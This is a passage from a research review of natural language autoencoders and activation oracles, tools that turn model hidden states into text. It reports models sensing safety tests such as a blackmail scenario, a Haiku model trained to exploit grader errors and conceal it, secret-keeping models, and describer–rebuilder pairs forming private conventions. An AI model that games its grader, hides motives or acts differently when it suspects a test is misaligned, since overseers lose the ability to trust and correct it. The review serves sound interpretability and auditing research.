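Researchers most want such descriptions for things a model does not say, such as that it suspects it is in a safety test. During the blackmail test, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had expressed no suspicion. To measure this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. There is no independent record of what the model believed, so they made three changes that should alter its suspicion and checked whether the measure followed:

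- They compared tests with real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, the measure flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% from a popular coding benchmark, but under 1% of real conversations.
- They added or subtracted a direction computed from prompts that stated that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
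- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond in the same way. This is a strong objection to the first and third results, but a weaker one to the second, because that direction came from prompts that explicitly mentioned testing. Even so, representing the topic of testing is different from believing that a test is under way.

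The method also misses suspicions that the model states. On the blackmail test, the model stated a suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of the gap, but the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model stated it.

### How often the claims are true

The descriptions contain many errors that anyone can find by reading the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the text's subject.

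The rebuilder helps only a little in sorting true claims from false ones. When the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one would expect it to fall if true claims help the rebuilder more. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

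One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score the accuracy of claims in descriptions of Qwen3-8B's states, and added the score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since a phrase such as "academic event or presentation announcement" is hard to get wrong. Adding the score only for the last fifty steps improved accuracy substantially with little loss of detail. But the scorer can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about what the model is thinking don't affect the score, so their accuracy could improve only as a by-product.

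### Starting from false descriptions

If the objective favoured truth, training should correct a describer that starts out writing falsehoods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the usual number of documents. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one NLA. For another, it identified the important features of the text and then wrote related but false statements. For example, when the text was about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

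The table gives the results for 1,000 new texts. Opus 4.8 judged the claims, and "plausible" means true of the text. The experiment cannot measure whether a claim correctly describes what the model was thinking, because no one knows what that was. The state may not contain a claim that is true of the text, and if the model misread the text, a false claim could describe its state correctly.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
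|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the second NLA still made false claims more than 99% of the time. The training also made the ordinary NLA *less* accurate. Anthropic's larger NLA for Opus 4.6 also suggests that better reconstruction need not come with more accurate claims. It had a lower FVE, 0.61, but made far more true claims.

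Two other experiments by the same team seem at first to contradict this. In one, they ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", adapted from the Roman senator Cato. The describer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, for instance by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with affection, and at least one was about Carthage College.

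The results are consistent if training removes *uninformative* words rather than false ones. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every state takes up space without helping the rebuilder. But if the describer mentions Portuguese fishing villages only for texts about textiles, the rebuilder can learn that these villages mean textiles. The Carthage experiments therefore give some assurance that training will remove a fixed bias in Claude's summaries, but no assurance about errors that vary with the text.

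### Why false descriptions rebuild the state

The experimenters offer two explanations. The first is that a few accurate words account for most of the result. Even when Claude was supposed to say only false things, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and both NLAs learned to do the same. Given a passage about exercise machines that broke off in the middle of "exercise", both quoted the fragment *exer* but got most of the rest wrong.

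Good evidence supports this explanation. The last paragraph of a description usually concerns the final token, and removing it ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely changes it. An NLA that the team trained on last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing trained a rebuilder on the text's last twelve tokens instead of on descriptions. It reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the states at twelve positions. Much of the FVE in these models therefore reflects local wording.

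Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one at a time to a false alternative. The change noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. When the states were known to encode a topic, a similar control detected it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking the content words made it much worse. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends on the general subject and very little on the specific facts.

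The other explanation is that the false claims carry information, as in the fishing village example. Dingeto found false claims that work this way in small artificial settings where every fact about the text was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the rebuilder learned to rely on false wording. A separately trained rebuilder relied on that wording much less, so the original pair had developed a private convention.

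Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so a code in the choice of words is unlikely. The tests don't rule out a code in the content, because a faithful French translation of a false claim about Portuguese villages still mentions Portuguese villages.

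Both explanations may be partly right for the false-start NLA. One could separate them by deleting the correctly quoted words from its descriptions, retraining the rebuilder on the shortened text, and using it to rebuild the states. If the reconstruction remained good, the false claims would have to contain information about the states.

### Is this Quine's indeterminacy?

Two describers give conflicting accounts of the same states, and both satisfy the test almost equally well. That sounds like the indeterminacy of translation, and Denamganaï proves a result that comes closer to it than the experiment does. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one, such as swapping "mouse" and "horse" wherever they occur. Apply it to everything the describer writes, and have the rebuilder undo it before reading. The rebuilt state is then

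$$R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(D(h)))) = R(D(h))$$

so every reconstruction score stays the same, however misleading the descriptions have become. No FVE, even a perfect one, can show that words have their usual meanings. In practice their meanings come from Claude's summaries and from the penalty that keeps the describer near them.

The symmetry holds only for the reconstruction score, though. If we changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description from the swapped NLA, the rebuilder would treat "mouse" as it used to treat "horse", and the couplet would shift towards horses. The editing experiment on Opus 4.6 could have had that result, but it didn't. So we can tell the two NLAs apart by intervening, whereas Quine held that no observation could decide between his rival translations.

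The false-start experiment is even further from what Quine had in mind. Its two NLAs are not complete rivals, because they agree on the words that matter most for the reconstruction, and both leave about 30% of the variance unexplained. Anyone can also reject most of the second NLA's claims by reading the text, which is how the experimenters knew they were false. The experiment demonstrates a more ordinary problem, which is that one score is not enough to choose between descriptions. The best-supported reason so far is that the descriptions share the few accurate words.

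Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies the state and a part that explains it. For example, a description might read, "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough to rebuild the state. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts separately and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

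Denamganaï measured something similar, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. With a language model's help, he wrote true accounts of about 95 conversations per model, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". He scored each reader on a scale from 0%, its result with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect ranking. On Qwen, readers could use the NLA to tell which conversation an account belonged to, scoring 58% to 74%. But a language model that had to pick the true account over its false versions scored only 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. The logit lens gave at most 7%.

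These facts are clear from the conversation, so no one would use an NLA to find them. But if a method fails to distinguish trademark from copyright, there is little reason to trust its finer claims about motives. The NLAs for Claude may well do better, since their claims about themes are much more accurate.

### Do descriptions add anything to the input text?

Even a true description is of limited use if it only repeats what the model has just read. This problem predates NLAs. *Patchscopes*, a method from 2024, inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue the text. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in hidden states and is trained to answer questions about them. Researchers train it on questions with known answers, such as questions about an instruction in the original text.

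Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Patchscopes and LIT, an early oracle-type method, on questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no hidden states. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, and Patchscopes answered 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both. They also trained a model to recover the input text from the hidden states at all positions. Answering from the recovered text matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question.

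None of this proves that LIT works by reconstructing the text. It proves that such questions can't tell whether it does. For a sharper test, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, so that it knew facts that the reader did not. When a person's tastes followed stereotypes about their name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the facts among the people, it managed 3%, and when the names and facts were all made up, both methods scored zero on everything. The team then reversed the test, with a reader that knew the invented people and a model that did not. LIT still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so it was apparently answering from its own knowledge. (Some of this could be luck, because there were at most ten foods to choose from.)

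The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model's states may not have held much about these people in an accessible form. In a related test where the reader had learned the same facts, a linear probe on the states did only about as well as LIT, with 18% to 38% correct. The reversed test is stronger evidence, because the reader supplied facts that the model could not have had.

Newer oracles have related faults. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness as problems. They also say that oracles are hard to evaluate because readers can merely recover the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answers don't show how certain it is, and cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found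 that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. They prefer NLAs partly because an oracle can use the question to build a plausible answer, while an NLA isn't given a question.

For a given model, the text determines every hidden state, so anyone who knew the weights could compute the states from the text. Denamganaï uses this to argue that the states can add information beyond the text only about the model itself, such as a habit it acquired in training. A fair test of whether they do therefore needs a fact that is in the model's weights but not in the text, and a describer that does not already have that fact.

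Anthropic's best-known success does not quite meet that standard. Its researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that grades its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor using an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% using other tools. But the team had made the describer from a copy of the same trained model, so the describer could have learned about the grading errors from its own training, as Li and colleagues' readers had learned about the invented people.

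A test with secret words avoids this problem. Researchers had trained models to hint at a word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied describers that were made for the original models and had never encountered the secrets. Given the same text in three versions of one model, the describer gave three different answers, which it could not have done by recovering the text alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's states from those of the secret-keeping model, and the description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. So descriptions can reveal more than the input, at least when training has planted a single strong concept.

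In a less artificial test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog post's author, the historical period of an old book, or the native language of an English learner from an essay. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer, and worded the questions in 32 ways. With nearly every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own states than from the text. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. The descriptions therefore made explicit something that Qwen could not report, and a more capable reader would not have needed them. Some of the improvement may also have come from the describer itself, which had learned from summaries by a stronger Claude model.

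The most useful thing a sentence could add is the reason for an answer, but the results here are poor. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and tested whether the NLA's description revealed that the mark had caused the error. They found that neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results, and suggest that the states may hold little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Denamganaï's results on two other models indicate that states do hold some of this information. In a similar task, a linear probe could detect from a single state whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.
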